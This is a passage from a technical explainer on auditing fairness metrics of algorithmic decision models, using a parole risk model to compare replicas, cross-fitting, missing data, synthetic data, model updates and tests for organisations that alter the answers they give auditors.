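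Zaccour and colleagues give a lower figure. They estimate that an auditor with a replica of the parole model would need "approximately 160%" more data, or about 2.6 times as much, but they aimed for an overlap share of 0.90, not the full precision of the baseline. Audits with predictions reached 0.90 with 80 percent of the rows. An auditor who can use only 30 percent of the data for measurement needs 0.8/0.3, or 2.67, times as much data to have that many measurement rows. This comes to about 20,700 rows, including 6,200 for measurement. By the overlap formula, 70 percent of the rows would be enough for an overlap share of 0.90, and the multiplier would be about 2.3.

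### Choosing the ratio

The 70/30 split is a convention from machine learning, where the developer usually wants the best model and treats measurement as a check. Some evidence suggests that this split leaves too few rows for measurement even when the aim is to estimate a model's error rate. *Optimality of Training/Test Size and Resampling Effectiveness of Cross-Validation Estimators* (2015) found that, for many ways of scoring errors, the estimate varies least when half the data go to training and substantially more when the usual 70 to 80 percent do. *Test Set Sizing Via Random Matrix Theory* (2021) reached a similar result for linear regression with a moderate amount of data. Neither study examined disparities between groups.

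A simple model shows what the choice depends on for an auditor. Suppose there are n rows, of which the replica trains on m. Sampling error has a variance of s²/(n − m). Suppose also that the part of the replication error that comes from limited training data has a variance of c/m, so it shrinks as the replica gets more rows. The total

s²/(n − m) + c/m

is smallest when m/(n − m) = √c/s. An equal split is best if c equals s², which means that an extra training row helps as much as an extra measurement row. A 70/30 split is best only if c is more than five times s². The simulations suggest a much smaller c for the parole data, and so a split with at least half the rows for measurement.

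Fewer training rows could still cause a problem that this model leaves out. A replica trained on 2,325 rows may differ systematically from a deployed model trained on 18,000. For example, it may miss a pattern that occurs only in a small group, and every replica of that size would miss it too. The auditor can look for this by training replicas on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 rows and measuring them all on the same people. If the disparity is still changing between 2,000 and 4,000 rows, it may well be different at 18,000.

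Checks cannot make this extrapolation safe without assumptions. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) distinguishes the question of how well one fitted model performs from the question of how well a training method performs on average when it learns from n rows. The first is easy to answer with held-out rows. The second requires many times n rows if the auditor can study the method only by running it and assumes nothing about how it behaves.

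The parole auditor has 7,751 rows and wants to evaluate a method that learned from about 18,000. Suppose the method produces models that never make a mistake, and the auditor tests only whether its error rate is below 50 percent, with a 5 percent risk of a false positive. By Luo and Barber's bound, the test would succeed at most about 7 percent of the time, barely above the 5 percent allowed for a useless method.

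This worst case allows for training methods that behave erratically, such as one that works on 7,000 rows and fails on 18,000. Ordinary methods rarely do this, and the paper shows that the difficulty disappears if the method is so stable that its fitted models all perform almost identically. Moderate stability doesn't help. An auditor with the deployed model's predictions only has to answer the easy question, but one who uses a replica therefore relies on a strong assumption about the training method, which the simulations support for two datasets.

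### Measuring on every row with cross-fitting

The auditor can avoid most of the cost of the split by training several replicas, a technique known as cross-fitting. With five of them, it works as follows:

1. Divide the audit data at random into five equal parts.
2. Train a replica on four of the parts and use it to make decisions about the people in the fifth.
3. Repeat until each part has been left out once.
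4. Compute the parity metric on all the decisions together.

Each parole replica would train on about 6,200 rows, more than under the 70/30 split, and the measurement would use all 7,751 rows. No replica would make a decision about anyone in its own training data. If the rows were independent, the margin would return to about ±0.021, the same as with the deployed model's predictions.

The rows are not quite independent, because each person's data helps train the replicas that make decisions about others. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) studied the same problem in estimates of prediction error. In an extreme example with 90 rows and 1,000 features, intervals that should have missed the true value 10 percent of the time missed it 31 percent of the time. To miss it only 10 percent of the time, they would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide.

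The usual intervals became more reliable as the data grew, and in a linear model with 20 features they were reliable at around 400 rows. The parole auditor has thousands of rows and 18 features, so should need only a small correction. Someone with a few hundred rows could use the nested cross-validation that Bates and colleagues propose. It leaves out one part of the data, runs a complete cross-validation on the rest, and checks how far that estimate is from the error on the part left out. Repeating this many times shows how much to widen the interval. In their simulations, the corrected intervals were about 1.2 to 1.9 times as wide as the usual ones. Intervals from a single 80/20 split were about 2.2 times as wide, so cross-validation was still more precise after the correction.

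Cross-fitting also changes what the auditor estimates, because the result is an average over several replicas and does not describe any one of them. Bates and colleagues proved something similar for ordinary linear regression, where cross-validation estimates the average error of models that the same method would produce from other samples, rather than the error of the particular model fitted to the data. Their simulations with logistic regression suggested the same, though less strongly.

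This may disappoint a developer who wants to know about one particular model, but the auditor isn't interested in any single replica. Averaging over replicas makes the estimate steadier by removing some of the accidental patterns that each one picks up. But cross-fitting can't reduce the gap between the deployed model and the typical model its training recipe produces.

O'Connell and Speiser (2026) show in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* why dividing the data into parts is usually more efficient than averaging the results of many independent random splits. Random splits measure some people more often than others by chance, which adds noise, while dividing the data into parts counts every person equally. They also prove that the number of parts has no effect on the largest component of the variance, so the choice between five and ten matters little for precision. Using ten parts would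 give each parole replica about 7,000 training rows but would require training twice as many replicas. Their theory covers measures that average over people, such as an error rate. A parity metric is a difference between such averages, so the same reasoning should apply.

Zaccour and colleagues did not test cross-fitting. If it works as well for parity metrics as it does for prediction error, an auditor with a replica would need little or no extra data to match the sampling error of an audit that uses the deployed model's predictions. Their figure of 160 percent would then result from their use of a single split, and the replica's remaining disadvantage would be replication error.

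### Estimates with the wrong sign

Like Ji and colleagues, Zaccour and colleagues found that small samples often gave a disparity the wrong sign. When the true SPD was −0.07, the estimate was positive in 25 percent of 500-row samples and more than 10 percent of 1,000-row samples. An auditor who relied on one of these positive estimates might conclude that the parole model disadvantages White prisoners when it disadvantages Black prisoners.

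These rates are much higher than the standard-error formula predicts. With the Georgia dataset's mix of groups and 70 percent of people flagged, the standard error is 0.029 for 1,000 rows and 0.041 for 500. A gap of 0.07 is then 2.4 standard errors from zero with 1,000 rows and 1.7 with 500, so the estimate should have the wrong sign about 1 percent of the time with 1,000 rows and 5 percent with 500.

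| Rows | Reported wrong-sign rate | Formula | Formula with double resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | over 10% | 1% | 5% |
| 500 | 25% | 5% | 12% |

Zaccour and colleagues do not explain the difference, so any explanation is an inference. The double resampling described above may be one reason. If the reported rates count bootstrap results instead of one estimate per sample, the variance roughly doubles. This explains part of the difference, but the resulting rates are still about half of those reported.

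Another possible reason is that each of the 100 splits has its own retrained model, and these models vary. Cooper and colleagues found that for logistic regressions trained on COMPAS data, the gap in false positive rates averaged 2.1 percentage points with a standard deviation of 1.8. Gaps that vary this much relative to their size could easily change direction from one model to the next. But to raise the wrong-sign rate at 1,000 rows from 5 to 10 percent, the parole models' disparities would need a standard deviation of about 0.036. That much variation would have widened the baseline interval enough to contain about 90 percent of the estimates made from 30 percent of the rows. It contained only 72 percent, so retraining can explain only a small part of the difference.

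The reported rates would fit samples of 300 and 150 rows, for which the formula with double resampling gives 18 and 26 percent. A 70/30 split of 1,000 and 500 rows leaves that many for measurement, but nothing in the study confirms that Zaccour and colleagues counted the rows this way.

Until someone settles the discrepancy, auditors should calculate the risk for their own data instead of relying on either set of figures. Reporting an interval also removes most of the risk of naming the wrong group. If the true disparity is −0.07, an auditor with 1,000 rows and a margin of ±0.057 would report a disparity against the wrong group only if the estimate was above +0.057. By the formula, this happens less than once in 100,000 audits with 1,000 rows, and about once in 8,000 with 500 rows, where the margin is wider.

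## Missing features, missing values and synthetic data

The comparison at equal sample sizes assumed complete records, but auditors often receive files that lack a feature the deployed model uses or have blanks in some columns. Some organisations instead offer synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the real ones. The effect of each defect depends on how the auditor obtains the model's decisions.

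| Defect | Stored predictions | Queries | Replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | No effect on the metric | The model must decide without it | The replica can't learn to use it |
| Missing values | No effect on the metric | The model decides on incomplete records | The replica learns from incomplete records |
| Synthetic data | Depends on whether the link between group and prediction survives | The model decides about artificial people | The replica learns from artificial people |

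Suppose the parole board deletes the column for earlier convictions before sharing its file. If the file already contains the model's decisions, the statistical parity difference (SPD) is still −0.17, because the calculation uses only group and decision. The auditor does lose a possible explanation for the gap. Only missing group labels, decisions or, for metrics that use them, outcomes would affect the result.

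An auditor who queries the model must fill in the missing column. Some types of model, including XGBoost, have a built-in rule for blanks. For others, the auditor might enter the average value for every prisoner. If the missing column is the number of earlier convictions, a prisoner with none would then look the same as one with ten. Training a replica without the column can partly make up for the loss by giving more weight to related features, such as age at first arrest.

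### What happened in the simulations

Zaccour and colleagues ranked the 18 features in each dataset by their contribution to the model's predictions, then removed them one at a time, starting with the weakest. They removed features before obtaining predictions, so their results "with predictions" apply to predictions obtained by querying the model, not to stored ones. In a separate experiment, they deleted between 1 and 60 percent of the values in the five strongest features, but only for the underprivileged group. They cite an audit of a hiring tool in which Wilson and colleagues found that patterns of missing data did differ significantly between demographic groups.

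With the weakest feature removed, the overlap share averaged 0.60 for queries and 0.25 for a replica. With 1 percent of values missing, the averages were 0.72 and 0.25. The replica's low averages are partly due to its having used most of its rows for training, which limits its share to about 0.69 even with complete data. The averages also combine very different cases, and in the high-disparity ones the replica's overlap share was practically zero. The table shows the low-disparity cases, averaged over three metrics, and its first line gives the share to expect with complete data.

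| Defect | Parole, queries | Parole, replica | New York, queries | New York, replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Weakest feature missing | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 6 weakest missing | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 12 weakest missing | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| 1% of values missing | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| 5% of values missing | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
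| 20% of values missing | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

Losing the weakest feature made almost no difference for the parole model by either route. Zaccour and colleagues explain that this model relies on a few strong features, while the New York model spreads its weight over more features. They conclude that the parole metrics become unreliable once five to seven weak features are missing, and the New York metrics once two or three are. The parole figure must come mainly from the high-disparity case, since the low-disparity overlap share was still 0.92 with six features missing.

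Missing values affected the replica of the parole model much less than they affected the deployed model. With 20 percent of values missing, the replica's overlap share hardly changed, while the share for queries to the deployed model fell to 0.04. This is probably because only the replica had been trained on incomplete records.

Missing-value rates of 1 percent and 20 percent had such different effects on queries because they leave very different shares of the group with incomplete data. If 1 percent of the values are missing at random from each of five features, about 5 percent of the group lack at least one value. The group's clearance rate can then change by at most about 0.05, and only if every affected decision changes in the same direction. If 20 percent are missing, about two-thirds of the group lack at least one value.

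The New York results look more worrying, but sample size may explain part of them. With the weakest feature removed, the overlap shares for queries were 0.61, 0.60 and 0.59 on the three metrics. They were the same with 1 percent of values missing, although two unrelated defects are unlikely to do identical damage. If both experiments used only about 20 percent of the audit data, or 13,300 rows, the overlap formula with double resampling would give 0.59 for queries and 0.34 for a replica, very close to the results. Zaccour and colleagues do not mention using a smaller New York sample in either experiment, so this is an inference. If it is right, neither of the two mildest defects did measurable harm in the low-disparity cases.

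### The replica's failure in the high-disparity cases

The replica's overlap share in the high-disparity cases was about 0.69 with complete data. It fell below 0.01 when any features or values were missing, for both datasets, all three metrics and every amount of missing data in the paper's tables. Removing just the weakest of 18 features caused this drop.

Zaccour and colleagues attribute the replica's larger errors to its smaller audit sample, but the 0.69 already accounts for the sample's size. Sampling error also scatters estimates around the true value instead of moving them all away from it. By the overlap formula, sampling error alone would produce a share below 0.01 only if the parole auditor's sample had less than one row.

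The replica's estimates were consistently too low, but they did not fall further as more features went missing. If the missing features had caused the error, removing twelve should have produced a larger error than removing one. The error was therefore probably present before any feature was removed.

The artificial group labels could have produced it, because a replica's disagreements with the original model shrink the measured gap if the original model's predictions determined the labels. Let a be the share of that model's positive decisions that the replica reverses, and b the share of its negative decisions. If the original model gives a positive decision to a share p of a group, and reversals are equally common in both groups, the replica gives one to

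(1−a)p + b(1−p) = b + (1−a−b)p

The b at the start is the same for both groups, so it drops out of the difference:

replica's gap = (1−a−b) × original gap

If the replica reverses 10 percent of each kind of decision, a gap of 0.61 shrinks to 0.49, far outside the baseline interval.

The same process may have affected queries. With the weakest feature removed, the overlap share for SPD in the parole data was 0.93 in the low-disparity case and 0.12 in the high-disparity case. Changing a few decisions would have little effect on a gap between real groups but would shrink a gap that the original decisions had created.

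This explanation works only if the experiments differed, because the replica's own predictions probably determined the labels in the sample-size experiment. The study's code could settle this, but the paper doesn't link to any. The public repositories of the Synthetic Society Lab, Rocher's research group, include a tool for generating synthetic data but not the simulations.

If the explanation is right, only the low-disparity cases support the finding that replicas and predictions are equally reliable at equal sample sizes. But the near-zero overlap shares would then come from the artificial labels, so they would not show that replicas miss large disparities in real data.

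### Whether incomplete data understate disparities

In *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, a summary for general readers, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) conclude that incomplete data are more likely to lead auditors to underestimate disparities. They advise taking a worrying disparity seriously even if the data are imperfect. In their simulations, missing features did pull large disparities towards zero, but the artificial labels may have made this almost inevitable.

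In their results, queries also overstated the disparity when the model was close to parity and values were missing only for the underprivileged group. An organisation could reasonably object to a finding based on such data.

Missing features can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose the board's model gives credit for completing a course in prison, which 40 percent of Black prisoners and 20 percent of White prisoners have done. For a quarter of those in each group who completed one, the credit changes the decision from flagged to cleared. If an auditor queries the model without this information, and the model treats everyone as not having completed a course, the measured clearance rate will be 10 percentage points too low for Black prisoners and 5 points too low for White prisoners, so an SPD of −0.17 would appear as −0.22.

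Zaccour and colleagues also audited random forests trained with differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single person in the data. In the high-disparity cases, missing features shifted the estimates more than for ordinary models, whatever the amount of noise. They recommend including every feature for such models, however unimportant it seems.

### Synthetic data in place of real records

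Synthetic data appeal to organisations that want to share individual rows without exposing real people. Zaccour and colleagues note that the consulting company Deloitte and the non-profit Algorithm Audit both present such data as viable for audits. To test this, they trained several generators on 7,500 parole rows and 20,000 New York rows, then drew 100 synthetic samples of the same size from each. The overlap shares below are averages over both datasets, both levels of disparity and three metrics.

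| Generator | How it works | With predictions | With a replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian copula | Fits each column, then the correlations between columns | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CTGAN | One neural network produces records and another tries to tell them from real ones | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| CopulaGAN | Combines the two methods above | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| PrivBayes | Predicts each column from a few others, adding noise for privacy | 0.08–0.09 | 0.09 |

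In the high-disparity cases, every overlap share was zero to two decimal places. The first three generators produced somewhat larger gaps when the real gap was larger, but still understated it. PrivBayes data suggested parity regardless of the real disparity. PrivBayes also had the best single result in the table's data, 0.84 on the equal opportunity difference in the low-disparity parole case, but this is not a reason to prefer it, because the real difference there was probably close to zero.

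A generator can hide a disparity by weakening the link between group and features. Suppose it replaces the race label of a random share r of the prisoners with a label drawn from the whole prison population. In each group in the synthetic data, a share 1−r of people are then correctly labelled, and the remaining share r resemble the average prisoner. Any gap in clearance rates is multiplied by 1−r. With r at 0.6, an SPD of −0.17 becomes −0.07, even if the synthetic columns for race, age and convictions each have exactly the same distribution as the real ones.

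The noise in PrivBayes is probably not the main problem. Raising its privacy setting, ε (epsilon), from 1 to 5 reduces the noise and weakens privacy, but it did not improve the average overlap share.

### More favourable studies

Yuan and Wang (2025), in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, reach a more positive conclusion. They propose that auditors generate synthetic data as soon as they receive real records, then delete the originals and use the synthetic copy to audit future models. They tested five models on three datasets with six fairness measures, averaging across 100 synthetic copies. For every model, the average difference between the measures on real and synthetic data was below 0.1, which they regard as a good approximation.

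That standard is too lenient because most of the real values were small. The table compares their results with those of an imaginary auditor who reports 0 for every measure, whatever the data.

| Dataset and model | Average error with synthetic data | Average error if the auditor always reports 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Census income, random forest | 0.078 | 0.092 |
| Census income, logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 |
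| Census income, nearest neighbours | 0.095 | 0.111 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.073 | 0.087 |
| Diabetes, random forest | 0.008 | 0.011 |

The synthetic data were only slightly better than no data. For the random forest on census income, the gap between men and women in the rate of positive predictions was 0.193 on the real data but 0.011 on the synthetic data, so an auditor using the synthetic data would have missed it.

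The errors sometimes exaggerated disparities instead of hiding them. On the COMPAS data, the gap in true positive rates between men and women was 0.018 in the real records and 0.083 in the synthetic ones.

Yuan and Wang's generator keeps only the strongest links between pairs of columns that together form a tree. With 15 columns, the tree keeps 14 of the 105 possible links. A model's decisions may depend on several features that each differ a little between men and women, and the tree can lose most of those differences. Yuan and Wang report that adding the link between group and outcome made the synthetic data more accurate, so an auditor who knows which relationships matter can improve the data.

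*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence for synthetic data, though for a different problem, in which the auditor's file doesn't record the protected group. For example, the parole file might contain each prisoner's neighbourhood but not their race, while a separate census file gives the racial mix of each neighbourhood. In one version of the method, the auditor keeps the parole records as they are and assigns each person a race at random, in proportion to the mix in their neighbourhood.

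They tested three such methods on census income, COMPAS and German credit data, after splitting each dataset's columns into two files with one column in common. The best versions came very close to the real metrics. Their error in average odds difference was 0.000 by race on COMPAS, 0.003 by race on the census data and 0.005 by sex on the German data. Errors for age groups in the German data were larger. The methods generally did better than CTGAN, even though CTGAN was trained on the complete records.

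These methods work only if the shared column captures everything that links the protected group to the other columns. For example, a model might clear 30 percent of Black prisoners and 50 percent of White prisoners in a neighbourhood where the two groups are equally large. If the auditor assigns race at random within that neighbourhood, both groups will appear to have a clearance rate of 40 percent, so the audit will miss this gap and detect only those between neighbourhoods.

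The test on census data was favourable because one of the shared columns, "relationship", has categories such as husband and wife, which reveal the sex of many people. An auditor whose shared columns are less informative could get much worse results, and can't test the assumption because neither file contains all the columns. Ramineni and colleagues suggest that future work could calculate the range of metrics consistent with both files instead of choosing one set of assumptions.

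If the organisation's concern is privacy and the auditor needs only a parity metric, noisy group totals are better than synthetic rows. Zaccour and colleagues added random noise to the counts in each group's confusion matrix. With ε at 0.5, which protects privacy more strongly than either PrivBayes setting, the noise typically changes a count by about three people. That hardly matters in a group of several thousand, but it matters more in small groups. All the estimates from the full audit data fell inside the baseline interval. The auditor can't use the totals to investigate causes.

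### Checking whether the data are complete enough

An auditor who relies on queries or a replica can check for most of these problems before reporting a result.

1. **Ask for the feature list.** The list should explain how the organisation codes each feature and handles blanks. The American Statistical Association's *NIJ Recidivism Challenge Dataset* describes the Georgia parole file as having 54 columns, while the simulated model used 18. Some of the others record arrests within one or two years of release. A replica that used them to predict arrest within three years would be very accurate, but it would rely on information that a parole board can't have.

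2. **Count missing values by group.** For each feature, the auditor should compare the share of blanks among Black and White prisoners, then count how many people in each group lack at least one feature the model uses. Deleting incomplete rows is risky, because the people who remain may not represent their group.

3. **Calculate the worst case.** An auditor who queries the model can count everyone with an incomplete record first as cleared and then as flagged. Suppose 10 of 200 Black prisoners and 2 of 200 White prisoners have incomplete records, and the model clears 76 and 113 of the others. The clearance rate is then between 0.38 and 0.43 for Black prisoners and between 0.565 and 0.575 for White prisoners, so the SPD lies between −0.195 and −0.135 before allowing for sampling error. This range does not work for a replica, because missing values also affect what it learns.

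4. **Drop columns and measure again.** The auditor removes one feature at a time, queries the model again or retrains the replica, and computes the metric on the same people. Using the same people removes much of the sampling error from the comparison. For a replica, the auditor should average over several training runs, so that chance differences between them don't look like the effect of a feature. If the SPD moves from −0.15 to −0.05 without earlier convictions, the result depends heavily on the accuracy of that column. This check can't reveal the effect of a feature the auditor never had. The error-correlation test that Tan and colleagues devised can detect some of those, but it requires the deployed model's scores.

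5. **Check synthetic data against real totals.** If the organisation offers synthetic rows, the auditor should ask it to run the model on the real records and supply the number of people flagged and cleared in each group, with noise if necessary. If the synthetic rows give a different gap, the auditor should use the real totals and treat any explanation drawn from the synthetic rows with suspicion.

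## Checking that the predictions come from the model in use

Complete records are of little use if the accompanying predictions differ from the ones people received. The predictions can differ because the organisation ran the model on a different technical setup, has updated it since the audit, or altered the predictions for the auditor.

### The same model on a different setup

A model's scores can depend slightly on the computer that runs it, because hardware and software differ in how they round numbers and in what order they add them. *Same Model, Different People* examines how much this matters for fairness audits by keeping the model, records, threshold and audit code the same and changing only how the computer runs the model. It covers small tabular models and two language models used as classifiers, tested on records of income, employment, mortgage lending and hospital readmission.

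Changing only the arithmetic had little effect. A faster but less exact method of multiplication changed 41 of the smaller language model's 204,204 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another. No audit verdict changed under the tests the researchers had fixed in advance. In a later analysis with survey weights, which adjust the sample to match the population, one gap moved from 0.04999 to just above the tolerance of 0.05. None of the decisions from logistic regression or XGBoost changed, so the parole auditor can probably ignore this issue.

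Lower-precision formats, which organisations commonly use to run large models, had larger effects. In one test, a language model with 24 billion parameters predicted from 20,000 census records whether people had a job. The audit compared how often the model predicted a job for men and for women.

| | Full precision | 8-bit format |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people selected | 45% | 54% |
| Gap between men and women | 0.0567 | 0.0417 |
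| Gap when both setups select the same number of people | 0.0567 | 0.0541 |
| Gap with survey weights | 0.0550 | 0.0478 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, the model failed at full precision and passed in the 8-bit format. Most of the difference arose because the 8-bit version selected more people, as a lower threshold would. When the researchers adjusted the threshold to select the same number of people, the model failed in both setups. The 8-bit version also ran on different software, and that software alone, with the model in a 16-bit format, reduced the gap to 0.0516.

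The change from 0.0567 to 0.0417 is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95 percent interval runs from −0.024 to −0.006, but with survey weights the interval includes zero. The full-precision gap had an interval from 0.043 to 0.070, so a careful auditor would have called the result inconclusive instead of failing the model. The researchers conclude that the verdict depended on the setup, but not that the 8-bit format is fairer. No setup changed a verdict under the 80% rule.

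The study recommends that the auditor list the acceptable setups before scoring anything, including the one the organisation uses and a high-precision reference. If the organisation wrote the list, it could pick a setup on which its model passes. The auditor then runs each setup twice and reports the range of results. At the prices in the study, scoring 20,000 records at full precision with the larger model would cost about $8 in processor time. If the model runs on another company's servers, the auditor currently has no way to verify the setup and should disclose this in the audit report.

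### How long an audit result lasts

An audit describes one version of a model, but organisations often change their models later, and sometimes during the audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of polarization on Facebook.

After an update, the auditor's simplest option is to ask for the new version's decisions on the same records and see which ones changed. Suppose the file covers 1,000 Black and 1,000 White prisoners, and the update changes 4 percent of the decisions in each group. The statistical parity difference (SPD) on these records can't have moved by more than 0.08, the sum of the two groups' rates of changed decisions. The margin of error for the change in SPD is at most about 0.018. If the auditor used a new sample of the same size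 instead, and the model flagged 70 percent of each group, the margin would be about 0.057.

Yan and Zhang asked whether an auditor could choose queries so that the result would survive later updates, which they call manipulation-proof estimation. As before, they assume that the auditor knows the class of model. The method works by elimination:

1. Start with every model in the class.
2. Query the deployed model about one person and discard every model that would have given a different answer.
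3. Find the highest and lowest disparity among the remaining models.
4. Repeat until those two values are at most 2ε apart, then report their midpoint.

The reported figure is within ε of the disparity of every model in the class that matches the queried answers, so it stays valid if the organisation switches to any of them. The guarantee does not cover an update that leaves the class or changes any of those answers. The auditor can check whether the answers have changed by submitting the same queries again.

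A random sample provides no such guarantee. Suppose there are 2,000 Black prisoners, and the model is flexible enough to treat each one independently. An auditor who queries 1,000 of them at random will get a good estimate of the current model's clearance rate for the group. But an updated model could give the same 1,000 answers and decide differently about everyone else, changing that rate by as much as 0.5.

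Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculate in *Fairness Auditing* how much the gap could still grow after an audit. Among the 400 people in the parole example, the model flagged 86 White prisoners and cleared 80 Black prisoners. Reversing any of these 166 decisions would widen the gap. If the auditor holds the board to its answers about B of them, the gap can still grow by

(166 − B)/200

where 200 is the size of each group. Even if the auditor picked 100 of the most useful people to check, the gap could grow by 0.33, from 0.17 to 0.50. This is a worst case, because few real models can reverse individual decisions at will. When Verma and colleagues searched for the most biased logistic regressions and neural networks that would still match the audited answers, the gaps grew by less than the formula allows. Larger audits reduced the growth but did not eliminate it.

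As with ordinary estimation, no strategy for choosing queries does better than random sampling if the model can fit any data. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*

For simpler models, the guarantee may be too strict to be useful. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu point out that Yan and Zhang's method needs about as many queries as reconstructing the model. A new model that had to give the same answers to all those queries would be almost the same as the old one, so the organisation could hardly improve on the old model. They propose instead that the organisation tell the auditor what kind of model it plans to adopt. The auditor then looks for models of that kind whose disparity is within ε of the current model's, and the organisation can switch to any of them. The new model may decide differently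 about many individuals, as long as the gap between groups stays about the same.

The number of records this requires grows with 1/ε² and with the "SP dimension", which measures how many patterns of treatment across the groups the new class of models can produce. For classes with an infinite VC dimension, no number of records is enough. Ajarra and Basu tested the method on a logistic regression that an organisation wanted to replace with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 records, the error in the estimated disparity was 0.023 on the COMPAS data and 0.008 on data about students' grades. Both errors exceed the 0.005 limit that Ajarra and Basu state, but they are small compared with the sampling error of a typical audit of that size.

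An audit can go out of date even if the model never changes. If the board starts to consider different kinds of prisoners, the same rule can produce a different gap.

### Testing whether the answers are plausible

An organisation may also give the auditor different answers from those it gives the public, sometimes by mistake. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues mention errors in Facebook data that undermined published academic work. They also cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta had tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then removed the advertisements those searches would find.

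Altering a few answers can change an audit's result. Godinot and colleagues calculate that in an audit of 400 people split equally between two groups, changing two answers can reduce the gap between the groups by 0.01. The auditor can't detect this from the answers alone, because a fair model could have produced the same ones.

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, propose a test that uses a private dataset of people whose correct outcomes the auditor already knows. The auditor asks two questions about the organisation's answers:

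1. Are they fair? The auditor computes the parity metric as usual.
2. Are they plausible? The auditor calculates how often the answers disagree with the known outcomes. If this error rate is above a threshold that a genuine model should meet, the auditor suspects that someone has altered the answers.

The second question is useful because answers that differ from the model's real predictions are usually less accurate. In the parole example, the board would have to report 34 flagged Black prisoners as cleared to bring the SPD from −0.17 to 0. Two-thirds of the flagged Black prisoners were arrested again, so if the board chose the 34 at random, about 23 of the new answers would be wrong and 11 would be right. The error rate for all 400 people would rise from 28.5 to about 31.3 percent.

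If the board knew the outcomes, it could choose the 34 from the 40 flagged Black prisoners who had no new arrest. Its answers would then look both fairer and more accurate than the real ones. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove more generally that an organisation that knows which answers the auditor would accept as plausible can always pass both tests, provided that some set of answers passes both. The organisation has to see people's features to make predictions, so the auditor mainly needs to keep the outcomes secret. That would be difficult in the parole case, because the board could look up arrests itself. It is easier when the auditor has paid experts to label new cases.

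Tightening the threshold catches more altered answers but risks accusing honest organisations. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest starting from the error rate of the best available models for the task. In their experiments, they used the lowest error rate among a set of models they had trained. An honest organisation with a slightly worse model would fail this test. They avoid this problem in their theory by assuming that the genuine model always passes.

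The researchers trained models to predict employment from census records and to recognise features of celebrities' faces in photographs. They then altered the models' answers with four standard methods for making a model fairer. The altered answers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, which in most cases was nearly all of the original disparity. The researchers also measured how much of this the plausibility test could prevent, using between 100 and 5,000 records. Adding records reduced the disparity that could escape detection to zero only when the task was to recognise whether someone was smiling. In the other cases, some disparity could stay hidden however many records the auditor used.

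Recognising a smile is easy, so good models make few mistakes and even a small number of altered answers stands out. Rearrest is much harder to predict. If the best parole models were wrong about 32 percent of people, the altered answers in the example above would pass the test, because their error rate is only 31.3 percent.

The test also depends on the two groups having different rates of new arrests. If the rates were the same, making the answers more equal would not tend to move them away from the outcomes, and under the paper's assumptions the chance of detection would be zero.

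### A second use for replicas

An auditor who has both predictions and outcomes can also check whether the predictions are plausible by training a few hundred replicas and comparing the supplied predictions with theirs. Suppose the replicas' SPDs range from −0.21 to −0.05, but the supplied predictions give −0.01. Or suppose the supplied predictions disagree with a typical replica's on 20 percent of the White prisoners and 35 percent of the Black prisoners, mostly by clearing Black prisoners whom the replica flags. Either result would be a good reason to ask the board for an explanation.

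Neither would prove that the board had altered its predictions. Because of model multiplicity, a model's genuine predictions can differ from those of nearly every replica, especially if the organisation searched for a less discriminatory model. Altered predictions can also fall within the replicas' range. The check is therefore better at finding large discrepancies to investigate than at confirming that predictions are genuine.

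### Comparing the answers with decisions people received

Records of real decisions are stronger evidence. For example, former prisoners could give the auditor copies of letters that state whether the model flagged them. The auditor then compares the letters with the predictions the board supplied. If the board altered a share a of its answers, and the auditor has letters from k randomly chosen people, the chance of finding at least one mismatch is

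1 − (1 − a)^k

| Share of answers altered | 20 letters | 50 letters | 100 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 64% | 92% | 99% |
| 8.5% | 83% | 99% | over 99% |
| 17% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |

Altering 34 of the 400 answers corresponds to the 8.5 percent line. But all 34 concern Black prisoners, so 17 percent of the answers about that group are altered. An auditor with time to collect only 20 letters would do better to collect them all from Black prisoners, although this would miss changes to answers about White prisoners.

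The board must not know whose letters the auditor has, or it could answer truthfully about those people. Godinot and colleagues allow for this by assuming that the organisation recognises 20 percent of such checks. They calculated that, in an audit of 1,389 people in the COMPAS data, the organisation would have to alter 39 answers to hide half of a racial gap of 0.164. An auditor with 50 checks would have a 68 percent chance of noticing.

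They also propose a way to raise this chance. The organisation makes predictions for a larger set of people and commits to them, so it can't change them later. The auditor then retrieves some of the predictions using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides which ones the auditor has chosen. In the COMPAS example, the organisation would have to alter 156 of 2,778 answers to be reasonably confident of passing, and 50 checks would detect this 90 percent of the time. The method adds little computing time but works poorly when the gap and the smaller group are both small. On a hate-speech dataset where the smaller group made up 8 percent of the data, the chance of detection with 50 checks was below 3 percent.

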